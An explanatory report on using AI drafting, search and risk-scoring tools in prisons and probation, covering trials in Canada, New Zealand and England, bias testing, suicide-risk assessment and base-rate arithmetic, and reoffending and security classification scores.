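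But the new search may make officers more likely to trust an empty result. With keyword search, an officer who found nothing knew she might have chosen the wrong word, and tried another. The ministry wants to reduce these repeated searches, and a tool that handles synonyms gives her less reason to doubt an empty list. If she then writes "no recorded concerns about self-harm" in an assessment, she is presenting the result of one search as a statement about the man. A colleague who reads it can't tell whether she read all 500 entries or searched for a single word.

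### Where compiling becomes assessing

Drafting tools often begin with a search too. In a method called retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages and a language model writes from them. Calder and colleagues explain that this reduces fabrication but doesn't prevent it, because the search may miss the right document or the model may still write something false. A missed passage is also harder to notice in a draft, because the officer is reading finished paragraphs rather than a list of notes that she knows is a selection.

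Software that drafts a report on a man entering prison has to select documents and passages from his file, then extract facts such as his previous convictions, jobs and addresses. The Ministry of Justice already has an extraction tool, Laurium, which analysts use to turn free-text case notes into structured data. They have applied it to subjects such as parental imprisonment and children on remand. If Laurium misread one note in fifty at random, a study of thousands of people might still reach the right conclusion, but a misread note in a report on one prisoner could affect which prison he goes to.

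Next, the software has to deal with contradictions. Dates can resolve some of them, as when an old report has the man living with his mother and a later note records that she has thrown him out. They don't help if the police summary records that he threatened the householder, but he says he ran as soon as the lights came on. Including only one of these accounts in the draft would mean assessing which is credible, not just compiling the file. The software could instead include both with their sources and leave the officer to judge.

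Choosing what to include in a report also takes judgement, since leaving out a good year in the workshop gives a worse impression of the man. But this choice, unlike deciding who is telling the truth, can follow rules that an agency writes in advance, such as including every conviction and every disciplinary finding from the past five years. The agency can then check that the software followed them.

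The last step is to write conclusions, such as "he has limited insight into his offending", which are assessments even if every fact behind them is correct. The English pilot for pre-sentence reports stops well before this step, because the software drafts notes of the interview and the officer writes the report. Other proposals are less clear. The government's AI action plan, in a passage reproduced on the blog *a brave new probation world* (2025), suggests that prison officers could search notes to "identify risk indicators or rehabilitation opportunities". If an officer asks for risk indicators instead of searching for a specific word such as "cannabis", the software partly determines what matters.

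### Canada's trial with criminal profiles

Correctional Service Canada, which runs the country's federal prisons, has tested AI on the criminal profile report, which involves all of these steps. Staff prepare one for each prisoner at intake, using scores of official documents. It covers the prisoner's offences, any pattern of violence, mental health, addiction, family background and trauma, and sometimes includes victims' statements. Nora Demnati, a defence lawyer, told the Toronto Star that the report "will have an impact on everything else that comes".

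The government paid the consulting firm Accenture $123,000 to run the trial from February to the end of May 2026, according to *Canada's government is testing AI in prisons to create profile reports* (Ramzy, 2026). The contract became public after a Conservative MP asked for details of all federal AI contracts. A spokesperson said the trial focused on "document review, analysis and information extraction". Document review and information extraction mostly involve compiling, but analysis could range from sorting documents by date to explaining why someone offends.

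Testing on anonymised and artificial documents protected prisoners but limited what the trial could show. Real files contain contradictions, misfiled pages and allegations that nobody followed up, and artificial files probably contain fewer. The prison service said the limited testing had restricted how well it could assess bias, and that it would need to test more thoroughly if the work went further. In early June it had made no final decision and expected to finish evaluating the trial by the end of the month.

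Jennifer Evans, the AI analyst who warned that errors would spread, also expects AI to fabricate more when text is full of names and other specifics, as criminal profiles are. She thinks careful checking could take up all the time the software saves. Officers can check a draft much faster if its sentences link to pages in the file, but links don't help them find omissions. Jenny Kwan, the New Democratic Party's public safety critic, worried about both false statements, which could violate a prisoner's rights, and omissions, which could put staff or victims in danger. She wanted the government to consult widely, but the Union of Safety and Justice Employees and the privacy commissioner's office both told Ramzy that nobody had consulted them.

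Demnati fears that AI would worsen existing bias against Black and Indigenous prisoners. The public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, suggested that a "neutral system" might deal with individual bias better than human decision-makers, though he stressed that people would still have the final say. Demnati called this view a "bit naive". The minister's argument has some support, since a recent auditor general's report found that the prison service had failed to remove barriers that persistently disadvantage some groups. But the software would draw on documents written by people in that same system.

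### Testing summaries for bias

Researchers can test whether software treats two groups differently by giving it the same file twice and changing only the group. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics did this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), the study behind the earlier finding that some models play down women's needs. He took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a version of each with the gender swapped. He then had four models summarise both versions and compared 29,616 pairs of summaries for sentiment, themes and word choice.

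The results varied greatly between models. Google's Gemma showed the largest differences. In one pair, it described the man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and described the woman, whose record was otherwise identical, as independent and able to look after herself despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of his measures, while the two older models, from 2019, showed some.

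Because the two versions of each record differed only in gender, real differences between men's and women's health can't explain the result. Rickman tested models from 2024 and earlier, so his findings may not hold for current ones, but a prison service could repeat his test whenever it changed models. The contrast between Gemma and Llama 3 suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal. Testing for racial bias would be harder, because names, neighbourhoods, languages and family history can all reveal someone's ethnicity, and a researcher would have to change all of these without altering the facts of the case.

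Bias can also show in single words. Calder and colleagues warn that a model drafting police documents may use the wrong pronoun for someone because of their job, or repeat victim-blaming language from its training data or from officers' own statements. An officer who noticed a wrong pronoun could correct it.

### Reports drafted against the rules in New Zealand

Staff can draft reports with a general-purpose AI chatbot. New Zealand's corrections department put Microsoft's Copilot Chat on its devices in November 2025, and about 30% of staff have used it. The department chose the free version, which isn't connected to its records, so staff must type or paste in any information they want Copilot to use. Department policy forbids them to enter personal information, including health details or anything about people under its management.

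Chief probation officer Toni Stewart said the department had found a "small number of incidents" in which staff broke the policy. The Otago Daily Times reported that RNZ, the public broadcaster, understood some staff had used AI to draft formal reports, such as those for Extended Supervision Orders. Courts use these orders to keep high-risk sexual and violent offenders under supervision after their sentences end, so an error in a report could contribute to years of restrictions.

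The department assessed the privacy risk where it found misuse, and had not notified the privacy commissioner of any breach when the newspaper reported the story. It said that whatever staff typed into Copilot stayed within its own systems. But a report can be wrong even if no information leaks. The department can search and export staff's prompts, so it could check the drafts against the files for errors. It could also use the prompts to check whether the number of incidents really is small.

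British policy on general chatbots is more permissive than New Zealand's in at least one respect. The Ministry of Justice offers Copilot Chat to all its staff and lists drafting and summarisation among its uses, whereas New Zealand's department limits it to content without sensitive information. A ban is easier to explain than a rule about which parts of a report AI may help with, but the New Zealand incidents suggest that some staff will break a ban when they have many reports to write and a drafting tool on the same screen.

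### Witness statements and police reports

Hertfordshire police tested a tool called ADA, which turned the transcript of a witness interview into a draft statement on the standard police form. One draft contained the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody in the interview had described her. The example comes from an evaluation of the trial that Calder and colleagues discuss. The evaluators interviewed users and others involved, and compared statements written by people with the tool's. But the two sets came from different interviews, so differences in quality may not have been due to the tool.

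An invented description can cause trouble even after an officer deletes it. The police should list the faulty draft among the prosecution's unused material, and the defence can use it in cross-examination to suggest that the witness first gave a different account. This is also why the trial made more work for disclosure staff and prosecutors. In a probation file, by contrast, correcting the draft usually solves the problem.

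Changes of style also matter more in evidence. A model may remove swearing because its developers trained it to avoid offensive language, but the exact words a suspect used can help to prove an offence. The model may also take the emotion out of a victim's account. If two officers use the same tool to write up the same arrest, their statements may be almost identical, and a defence barrister could suggest that they colluded.

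In the United States, Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells software called Draft One that drafts an officer's report from the camera's audio. *No Man's Hand* (Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of AI-assisted report writing with 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized American police department. Across 755 reports, the officers who had AI help did not write significantly faster, though the software may have improved since. Some states now require police to disclose when AI helped write a report.

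In England and Wales, a police case summary can also influence a sentence. The police write it before the charging decision. If the defendant pleads guilty, the prosecution bases its case on the summary, and there is no trial at which witnesses could contradict it. Sir Brian Leveson's review recommended that police and prosecutors use AI to summarise case files, and McClory-Tiarks and colleagues point out that this could affect how much information a probation officer has when writing a pre-sentence report. If the police summary leaves out that the defendant called the ambulance himself, the probation officer may never learn of it, even if she reads the papers carefully.

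### How one wrong sentence spreads

In an invented Canadian case, guards search the cell of a man on remand, find a blade in his cellmate's mattress and write an incident report that names both men. When the first man enters federal prison, software drafts his criminal profile and includes the line "He was found with a blade while on remand." The intake officer has dozens of documents to check against the draft. The claim is believable for a man convicted of robbery, and she approves it.

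Ten months later, another officer reviews his security level. She reads the profile but doesn't open the incident report, and writes that he has "a history of possessing weapons in custody". She is describing a single event as a history, and she doesn't cite a source. She recommends that he stay at medium security, and her manager agrees. The decision keeps him out of a work programme at a minimum-security site, where he could have shown that he copes well with more freedom.

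When he becomes eligible for parole, his parole officer reads both documents. She writes that weapon possession has kept him at medium security and that he hasn't yet shown he can manage with less supervision. He tells her the blade was never his. She records that he "minimises his conduct in custody", so his accurate denial counts against him.

The parole board has three documents that seem to agree about the blade, but the second and third authors relied on the first document. If the first document has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is also one in ten. If the authors had worked independently and each document had that same chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a thousand.

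Errors already spread in this way without AI. Howard Sapers, the civil liberties director who criticised the Canadian trial, was the country's Correctional Investigator from 2004 to 2016. In that role he often received complaints about outdated information in prisoners' files. He told Ramzy that copying this information can affect parole and classification, and can keep a prisoner out of a useful programme. Drafting software could add new false statements. It could also copy old ones into more documents, because including another paragraph of history takes no extra effort.

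If software also drafted the parole report, it would find two documents linking the man to a weapon and one saying the blade was in his cellmate's mattress. It would repeat the mistake if it accepted the version found in more documents. If it instead showed the parole officer the contradiction, with the date and source of each statement, she might open the incident report that nobody had read since intake.

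Correcting the profile at that point would not correct the security review, because the second officer put the claim in her own words. Someone would have to find every later document that relied on the claim, and semantic search could help. The security level and the missed work programme would still need a fresh decision.

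## Assessing mental health and suicide risk in custody

Staff who assess suicide risk may have only hours to do it. The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman's *Self-inflicted deaths in reception prisons* (2026) analysed 170 deaths between December 2020 and November 2025 in reception prisons, which mostly take people straight from court. Of these prisoners, 11% died within 48 hours of arriving and another 30% within the next three weeks.

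### From the police station to a hospital bed

The custody officer does the first screening by asking about illness and past self-harm. At many police stations and courts, nurses from a liaison and diversion service also look for people with mental health problems and pass on their concerns. If staff think a detainee may harm himself, they can attach a warning form to his escort record.

At prison reception, a nurse screens each new prisoner's health and an officer separately interviews him about his first night. The questions about suicide can be very brief, and a prisoner who wants to be left alone only has to answer no. *Predicting self-harm in prisoners* (Ryland, Gould and colleagues, 2020) tested a new screening tool at two English prisons where the existing health screen had a single question on whether the prisoner felt like harming himself or attempting suicide. According to *Risk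 factors for suicide in prisons*, a review of earlier research, screening on arrival tends to rely on one or two questions.

A nurse who is worried about a prisoner can refer him to the prison's mental health team. NICE's *Self-harm* (2024), the clinical guideline for England, calls for a private psychosocial assessment of anyone who has self-harmed. The clinician asks about the person's history, current troubles, upcoming events and sources of support. She also asks what purpose the self-harm serves, because the reasons may differ from one episode to the next.

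Prison staff run a separate process, called ACCT (Assessment, Care in Custody and Teamwork), for people at risk of suicide or self-harm. It usually runs alongside any treatment, according to *ACCT*, a guide from the prisoners' charity Pact. HMPPS's *Prison Safety Policy Framework* (2024) sets out the prison service's rules for ACCT. The service updated the *Prison Safety Policy Framework* (2026) this January, so some details may have changed.

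Under the 2024 rules, staff must open an ACCT when a prisoner has harmed himself or when they are concerned that he might. Within an hour, a trained co-ordinator writes an immediate plan that includes how often staff must check on him and talk to him. Within 24 hours, a trained assessor interviews him. If he refuses to talk, the assessor works from his records. The first case review must take place within 25 hours, and healthcare staff must attend it or send a contribution.

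At each ACCT review, the team sets the level of checks, the support the prisoner will get and the date of the next review. Staff make the checks at irregular times so that he can't predict them. They must hold an urgent review if his risk appears to rise, for example because he has started giving away his possessions or has just been sentenced. If four checks an hour are not enough, a member of staff watches him constantly. The team closes the ACCT once it has completed the support actions, but staff monitor him for at least another week and can reopen the ACCT within six weeks of closing it.

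Officers do most of this work. *Bridging assessment and treatment for repeat suicidality in prisons* (Fazel, Heathcote and colleagues, 2025) reports that a prison officer typically both opens and completes the ACCT, and describes the decision to close it as subjective. So when a government promises that people will still assess mental health, the person assessing a prisoner's suicide risk may well be a wing officer with some extra training.

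A prisoner too ill to be treated in prison may need to go to hospital. Two doctors must report that he has a mental disorder requiring hospital treatment, and the justice secretary can then order the transfer. Prison Reform Trust (2025), a charity, told a parliamentary committee that long waits for secure mental health beds leave severely unwell people in prison. Quicker paperwork might get the doctors' reports to the ministry sooner, but it wouldn't increase the number of beds.

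### What a transcript leaves out

Clinicians often organise what they observe into a mental state examination. It covers the person's appearance and behaviour, speech, mood, thoughts, perceptions, memory and concentration, and understanding of their own condition.

Suppose a nurse sees a man on his second day in prison. He hasn't washed, he has kept his coat on in a warm room and he rarely looks up. He speaks quietly and slowly. He tells her he is sleeping "all right" and that his mood is "fine", though his face doesn't move when he answers about his mood. When she asks whether he has thought of harming himself, he looks at the door for about ten seconds before he says no. Twice he turns his head as if someone had spoken, but he denies hearing voices.

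The transcript accurately records the detainee saying that he is sleeping all right, feels fine, hears no voices and has no thoughts of self-harm. Transcripts also capture spoken warning signs well, and this one includes his getting the day of the week wrong and his remark that his daughter would be better off without him. But it omits his appearance, his movements and his blank face when he said "fine". Some software records the length of a pause, but a ten-second pause could come from reluctance, medication, poor English or hearing a voice that isn't there.

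A recording of a single meeting can't show how a man has changed since the day before. If the nurse also met him at reception, she may remember that he was talkative and asked about phoning home. An officer may have noticed that he gave his tobacco away at lunch. Video analysis software could perhaps describe his bowed head, but someone who knew him would still have to say that he wasn't usually like this.

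A drafting tool for these notes should leave the appearance and behaviour sections blank, because anything a language model wrote there from the transcript would be a guess. The nurse would have to fill them in herself, and a colleague would know that the entries came from someone who was in the room.

### Warnings that staff had on file

A prisoner's behaviour can also mislead staff. A court remanded a man whom the ombudsman calls Mr B. His probation officer emailed the prison to ask for an ACCT, a nurse at court phoned with similar concerns, and his escort record included a warning that he had taken an overdose a month earlier. Staff at the same prison had also supported him through an ACCT during a previous sentence. The reception nurse decided not to open one, saying that he seemed cheerful, had been dancing in reception and denied any thoughts of suicide. Staff started an ACCT two days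 later, when they found him with a ligature around his neck. He died within a month.

That nurse relied on the kind of signs that a transcript leaves out. The ombudsman keeps finding cases like this and concludes that how a prisoner seems is not a reliable indicator of risk, particularly in the early days. In 21% of the 170 cases, staff should have started an ACCT on arrival but didn't. The main reasons were that they hadn't reviewed the recorded warnings, that prison and healthcare staff hadn't worked together, and that staff had relied too much on how the prisoner seemed.

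This is the best argument for giving AI a larger role in assessment. Staff already had much of the information they needed in emails, forms and old files, and a computer can search all of them without being distracted by a prisoner's cheerful behaviour. The ombudsman suggests that staff may lack the training or IT to use several data sources easily, and recommends that reception staff have "appropriate technology". Before the nurse meets a new arrival, software could search the escort record, earlier ACCTs and probation notes, then list every recorded suicide attempt, act of self-harm and warning with its date and source. Producing this list counts as compiling because the prison can decide in advance what belongs on it.

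Such a list might have helped Mr A, who arrived with depression, a history of alcohol use and a warning form about suicide and self-harm. The nurse who screened him had no access to the form. The officer who interviewed him had access but didn't consult the details or pass them on. Mr A took his life 11 days later. Software could have shown the nurse the form only if the prison had given her permission to see it, and with that permission she might not have needed the software.

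Three separate warnings about Mr B had reached the prison, so lack of information was not the main problem. Seeing the warnings together on one page might have changed the nurse's mind. Requiring her to either open an ACCT or write down why not might have helped more, because she would have had to explain why his good mood outweighed a recent overdose.

Scheduling is an easier task to hand to software. The ombudsman found that 41% of the deaths occurred near a court hearing, and in 32% of those cases staff had not adequately assessed the prisoner's risk afterwards. Mr D harmed himself on the day of his sentencing, and staff opened an ACCT. He then attended court by video link from another part of the prison and received a longer sentence than expected. Staff had left his ACCT document behind, and nobody assessed him after the hearing. He took his life later that day. Software could put an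 urgent review on a manager's list as soon as the court entered the sentence, without predicting anything about Mr D, but an officer would still have to go and talk to him.

AI could also do some of the writing. After an ACCT interview, the assessor has to record what the prisoner said across four forms. Software could draft these from a recording and copy facts, such as a daughter's name, from one form to the next. The ombudsman found poor record keeping in half of the cases where the prisoner had been on an ACCT. But the assessor would have to read the draft closely, because a tool has already recorded suicidal thoughts that one social worker's client hadn't mentioned.

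Records of checks need more caution because some are false. The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman's *Death of Mr Sean Higgins* (2025) found that staff had recorded checks on the morning of 7 February that they hadn't made. The ombudsman has found false entries in several other cases by comparing the record with CCTV footage. A language model summarising such a record might write that staff had observed the prisoner regularly and had no concerns. Software could do more good by comparing the entries with the CCTV footage, which prison governors now have to do as part of their quality checks.

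Better records might have prevented some of these deaths, but we can't tell how many from the ombudsman's findings, because the bulletin covers 170 prisoners who died and has no comparison group of people who arrived with similar warnings and lived. Of those who died, 69% had a history of self-harm or attempted suicide. But in the prisons that Fazel and colleagues studied, 58% of people on an ACCT had self-harm on record from their reception screening, and most of them had no further ACCT in the following three months. Many prisoners who are in no immediate danger will have a long list of old warnings.

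Finding more people at risk also helps only if the prison can do something for them. Fazel and colleagues know of no empirical evidence that ACCT reduces self-harm or suicide. The Prison Reform Trust argues that there are well-established ways to make prisons safer without new algorithms to predict risk, though it accepts that AI could give staff more time to rebuild relationships with prisoners. Each man in a closed prison should have a key worker, an officer who spends about 45 minutes a week with him. The ombudsman found problems with key work in 27% of the deaths, often because of staff shortages, so prisons could spend any hours that software saves on key work first.

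### Flags in summaries and sensors in cells

Software that lists a person's past suicide attempts by date leaves the assessment to the nurse. If it also adds a red banner saying "high risk of suicide", it has done part of the assessment itself. If one new arrival in ten has a banner, the nurse may start to treat the other nine as safe, which is a form of automation bias.

A summary can influence the reader even without a banner. The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman's *Death of Mr Anthony Warren* (2023) describes a man at Chelmsford prison who harmed himself at least 24 times in just over three weeks in 2019, usually with ligatures. Staff held 26 case reviews in that time and rated his risk variously as low, raised and high. The reasons he gave for harming himself included worry about his partner, fear for his safety, and wanting items such as phone credit, a vape or his medication.

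A language model could summarise this as "self-harms to obtain items", which would be true of some episodes, but HMPPS warns that labelling self-harm as goal-oriented or attention-seeking can be particularly damaging and can interfere with care. The model could also write "has tied ligatures almost daily since arrival", which would be just as true and much more alarming. A table of the method and his stated reason for each episode would be safer than either sentence, even if it took longer to read.

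Sensor systems typically use a camera or radar device to track movement in a cell, and software alerts staff when the pattern looks like an emergency. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)XX* (2024) suggests that image recognition linked to CCTV could detect suicide attempts. But it would allow AI surveillance of ordinary cells only where there is acute danger of self-harm or violence against others. It also warns that constant monitoring can cause psychological stress and reduce meaningful human contact.

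A sensor alert is easier to check than a prediction, because an officer can go to the cell and look. Checking one false alarm takes her a few minutes. But if a prison put sensors in 800 cells and each gave one false alarm a month, staff would answer about 27 a day, and after a few weeks they might respond more slowly.

A sensor can't replace the conversations that an ACCT requires either. English rules allow CCTV for a prisoner under constant supervision only as a last resort. Staff must watch the pictures at all times, keep trying to talk to him, and visit him regularly. A prison that relied on an automatic alert and sent the watching officer elsewhere would break these rules. A sensor could still back up the officer's checks, and would be most useful at night, when fewer staff are on the wing.

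### Why most alarms would be false

Software could also calculate a risk score from a prisoner's notes and raise an alarm if the score was high enough. But serious suicide attempts are rare even among new prisoners, and with such a low base rate, a tool that looks accurate can still produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose 10,000 people enter prison and 50 of them later make a serious suicide attempt. The tool has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of those 50 people. Its specificity is 90%, meaning it correctly leaves 90% of everyone else unflagged. These figures are invented, and they are better than the prison tools described below have achieved.

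| | Later makes a serious attempt | Makes no serious attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 995 | 1,035 |
| No alarm | 10 | 8,955 | 8,965 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The share of alarms that are right is called the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = true alarms / all alarms = 40 / (40 + 995) = 3.9%

About 96% of the alarms are therefore false, and the tool still misses ten people. For half of the alarms to be right at the same sensitivity, the tool would need a specificity of 99.6%, which means no more than 40 false alarms among 9,950 people.

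Suicide is rarer still, at about 1.6 self-inflicted deaths a year per 1,000 prisoners in reception prisons, based on the ombudsman's figures. *Risk factors for suicide in prisons* calculated how well individual risk factors would predict suicide at the average rate for England and Wales from 2011 to 2014. If staff predicted suicide for every prisoner with a current psychiatric diagnosis, about 0.3% of those predictions would be correct.

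Positive predictive value measures how often a tool's alarms are right, but people often misread a low one as meaning that the tool is usually wrong. The *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) puts it below 5% for suicide risk tools and concludes that they are "wrong over 95% of the time", though that is true only of their alarms. The invented tool classifies 8,995 out of 10,000 people correctly, or 90%. That doesn't make it good, since a tool that never raised an alarm would classify 9,950 of them correctly and help nobody.

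### Tests in English prisons

Ryland and colleagues tested a tool with 11 yes-or-no questions on 542 men entering Wormwood Scrubs and Woodhill prisons. A score of five or more counted as high risk. Over the next six months, 17 of the men harmed themselves while in prison. The tool had rated six of them as high risk and missed the other 11, a sensitivity of 35%. Of the 130 men it rated as high risk, fewer than 5% harmed themselves. The researchers concluded that staff should not use it to identify people at high risk.

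The researchers thought the tool might have limited use for ruling people out, because 97% of the men with low scores did not harm themselves. But the figure was also 97% for all the men in the study, so a low score gave staff almost no information. The tool did much better when the researchers weighted the questions differently and dropped two of them, but they tested this version on the same 542 men. Because there were only 17 cases of self-harm, the new weights may fit this group and work less well on other men. Perry and Horton (2020), in *Assessing vulnerability to risk of suicide and self-harm in prisoners*, revised another prison questionnaire, SCOPE-2, using 1,051 assessments and said it also needed further validation.

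Fazel and colleagues took a more promising approach than screening every new arrival. They estimated the chance that staff would open another ACCT within 90 days for someone whose last one had just closed. They built their model, RAPSS, on 754 people in seven prisons and tested it on 390 different people in 13 prisons, which is a much fairer test than reusing the first group.

On the new group, RAPSS scored 0.66 for how often it correctly ranked one person as more likely than another to have a new ACCT soon, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers counted anyone with a predicted chance of at least 25% as high risk, sensitivity was 58% and specificity was 72%. Both are well below the invented tool's figures, but 37% of the alarms were right, compared with 4% for the invented tool, because the base rate was higher. Of the people in this group, 22% had another ACCT within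 90 days.

RAPSS depends heavily on what staff do and write down. It predicts whether staff will open a new ACCT, which they do when they are worried about a prisoner, so it partly predicts staff behaviour. If officers opened an ACCT in response to a high score, the prediction would appear to come true. One of its nine factors is whether the reception screening recorded past self-harm. If a prisoner had self-harmed before but the nurse never asked, or a drafting tool left out his answer, RAPSS would put his risk about a third lower than it should.

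A language model that read the notes directly would have the same weakness. Staff write more about prisoners who worry or annoy them than about quiet ones who stay in their cells. HMPPS lists isolated prisoners among the groups at heightened risk, but their files may contain very little for a model to score.

### The clinical guideline and the remaining uses

NICE tells clinicians not to use risk assessment tools and scales, or categories of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm or to decide who gets treatment. They should instead assess what the person needs and how to keep them safe. Mental health professionals should also write a risk formulation, an account of why the person may harm themselves, what could make it more likely and what could help.

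The guideline rules out predictions by people as well as by software. According to NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide*, a summary of NHS England guidance, clinicians had judged about 80% of mental health patients who died by suicide to be at low risk at their last contact. One study listed in the University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* found that most scales predicted repeat self-harm no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings, and some did considerably worse. A prison that kept software out of suicide prediction would still have a problem if its staff kept rating people as low, raised or high risk, as staff did with Mr Warren.

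NICE says that criminal justice staff may need to adapt its recommendations for people outside healthcare, which could give prisons some leeway. Fazel and colleagues see the guideline as a move away from simplistic checklists, and argue that a better model could help services allocate resources and make assessments more consistent. Prisons have to divide scarce staff, and often do it by instinct. But NICE's wording makes no exception for well-designed tools, and a tool used to allocate resources can easily end up deciding who gets treatment.

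Some uses would avoid most of these problems. In the invented example, people with an alarm are nearly eight times as likely as the average new arrival to make a serious attempt. A prison could give all 1,035 of them a longer conversation on their first evening. The 995 false alarms would take up staff time but wouldn't harm the prisoners. False alarms could harm them if an alarm meant taking away a man's clothes or watching him constantly, both of which HMPPS treats as last resorts. A prison should also never refuse someone help because they had no alarm, since ten of the people who later made an attempt had none.

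A prison could also use scores to decide whom the mental health team sees first, provided the team saw everyone. If the team never reached the end of the list, the people at the bottom would go without treatment because of a score, which NICE forbids. It would be safer for managers to use the scores to plan staffing, or to find files with several serious warnings and no ACCT so that someone could check whether reception staff had missed anything.

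### Language models compared with clinicians

Researchers have begun to compare language models with clinicians on suicide risk, but mostly using online posts and invented conversations. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) tests models on sorting real online posts into four levels of risk. It also compares them with online platforms' moderation tools, and notes that such comparisons are scarce. It discusses a study by Kalinich and colleagues, who tested 127 openly available models on tasks including spotting suicidal thoughts in made-up text. Newer and larger models tended to do better, but special training for mental health or medicine did not reliably improve results. A prison service should therefore ask for test results before paying extra for a "mental health" model.

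In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, rated the same conversations between chatbots and simulated users. They rated how safely the chatbot responded, which is a different task from assessing the user. In the most common disagreement, the model rated a response as having high potential for harm and a clinician rated it as best practice. The model's ratings were closer to the clinicians' when the simulated user was in imminent danger and open about it. Agreement was weaker when the user disclosed less, though according to the study this result should be treated with caution. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

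Judd (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, had 43 therapists and trainees assess how one openly available model, OLMo-2-32b, replied to people showing signs of suicide risk. As the signs accumulated, the model became less likely to invite further conversation. Good clinical practice is to invite more conversation as risk rises, and an ACCT is likewise meant to give a prisoner at higher risk more contact with staff. Judd thinks other models might behave similarly but tested only this one. A prison would need to check a model for this behaviour before using it to ask prisoners screening questions on a device in their cells.

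Someone who posts online about wanting to die has chosen to reveal it, but a man arriving at prison may have good reasons to hide it, such as not wanting an officer to look through his hatch four times an hour. To test whether a language model could help assess such prisoners, researchers could give the model and a group of clinicians the same anonymised reception files, including the escort records, and compare their assessments with what happened over the next three months. They would need several thousand files to include enough serious suicide attempts. Some of the clinicians should also meet the prisoners, to measure how much a meeting adds to reading the file and how often it misleads.

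## Deciding security level, supervision and release

Most risk scores in prisons and probation estimate the chance that someone will reoffend or be violent. Reoffending and violence are far more common than suicide, so a smaller share of the warnings are false alarms. Agencies have used such scores for decades, and researchers have studied how well the scores predict and what happens when staff overrule them.

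### How a reoffending score works

OASys includes a statistical score for the chance that someone will reoffend. According to McClory-Tiarks and colleagues, this score was recently renamed from the Offender Group Reconviction Scale to the All Reoffending Predictor. Analysts built it from the records of people already sentenced, weighting facts such as age, sex, type of offence and criminal history.

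The version that probation adopted in 2008 took account of how quickly someone had built up a criminal record, using a figure called the Copas rate:

Copas rate = ln((1 + n) / (10 + t))

Here *n* is the number of times the person has been convicted or cautioned by police, *t* is the number of years between the first time and the latest, and ln is the natural logarithm. A man with nine convictions over five years gets ln(10/15), or −0.41. A man with nine over 30 years gets ln(10/40), or −1.39, which lowers his predicted chance of reoffending.

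These facts come from police and court records, so a badly drafted case note can't change them. But other scores in OASys also count things like drinking, housing and attitudes, which an officer rates after interviewing the person and reading the file. A false statement in a note can raise or lower those scores. The officer also uses her own judgement to rate the person's risk of causing serious harm as low, medium, high or very high.

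Analysts should test a reoffending score on people whose records they didn't use to build it, as with RAPSS, the model for people coming off an ACCT. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), explains the two usual measures. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the score ranks people by risk, on the same scale as the RAPSS figure, where 0.5 is chance. Calibration measures whether the predicted percentages are right. If 100 people each have a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should reoffend.

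A score can rank people accurately and still be poorly calibrated. If analysts doubled every prediction, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but an officer would see a risk of 40% where the true figure was 20%. Calibration can also worsen as crime changes. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues cite 2024 research that found the English tools needed revalidating for this reason.

The Ministry of Justice planned to replace OASys during 2026 with a system called Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths. It produces risk assessments and sentence plans, sends people text reminders of appointments, and may later make it easier to add AI. Any change to the wording of the questions could matter, as it did in Dutch probation, because the weights only fit the answers analysts used to calculate them.

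### Choosing a security level

Prisons in England and Wales give each male prisoner a security category, from A for those whose escape would be most dangerous to D for those who can live in an open prison. Staff look at his offence, sentence length, past escapes, behaviour in custody and any intelligence about gangs or drugs. A digital tool checks some of these records and suggests a category. Staff can propose a different one if they give reasons, and a manager approves the result.

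The US Federal Bureau of Prisons relies more on points. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*, which draws on the Justice Department's 2025 list of its AI systems, reports that the bureau's BRAVO tool uses "statistical techniques to predict potential for misconduct" among new prisoners and assigns security levels accordingly. Written rules override the points for some prisoners, such as those with very long sentences, by setting a minimum level. Staff can also place someone at a different level for a listed reason, such as medical treatment that only certain prisons offer.

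Michigan is about to change how it classifies its prisoners, about 32,000 people held at four levels numbered I, II, IV and V. FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan prisons using AI to determine inmate potential for violence* reports that Level I prisoners have the most freedom of movement and prepare for release, while Level V prisoners live under close supervision and concentrate on violence prevention and therapy. The level also affects a prisoner's chances after release, since people at lower levels may have more access to vocational training and higher education.

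The state's corrections department is due to start testing a new classification system at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026. According to the department's announcement, reproduced in Mathews (2026), *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, the system should predict future violence about 30% more accurately. The department developed it with Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states.

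Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, points out that the announcement doesn't explain how the department arrived at the 30%. It also leaves out what information the system uses, whether staff can override it and how anyone will check it for bias. The announcement doesn't call the system AI, although Recidiviz uses that term for its wider platform.

Without a method, the 30% could mean very different things. Suppose the current system has an AUC of 0.60. A 30% increase would take it to 0.78, a major improvement. But if the department means a 30% increase in the system's gain over a coin toss, which has an AUC of 0.50, the AUC would rise only to 0.63, and staff would hardly notice. The figure could also refer to the share of prisoners rated as dangerous who go on to commit violence. If that share is now 10 in 100, a 30% improvement would make it 13 in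 100, and the other 87 would still be false alarms.

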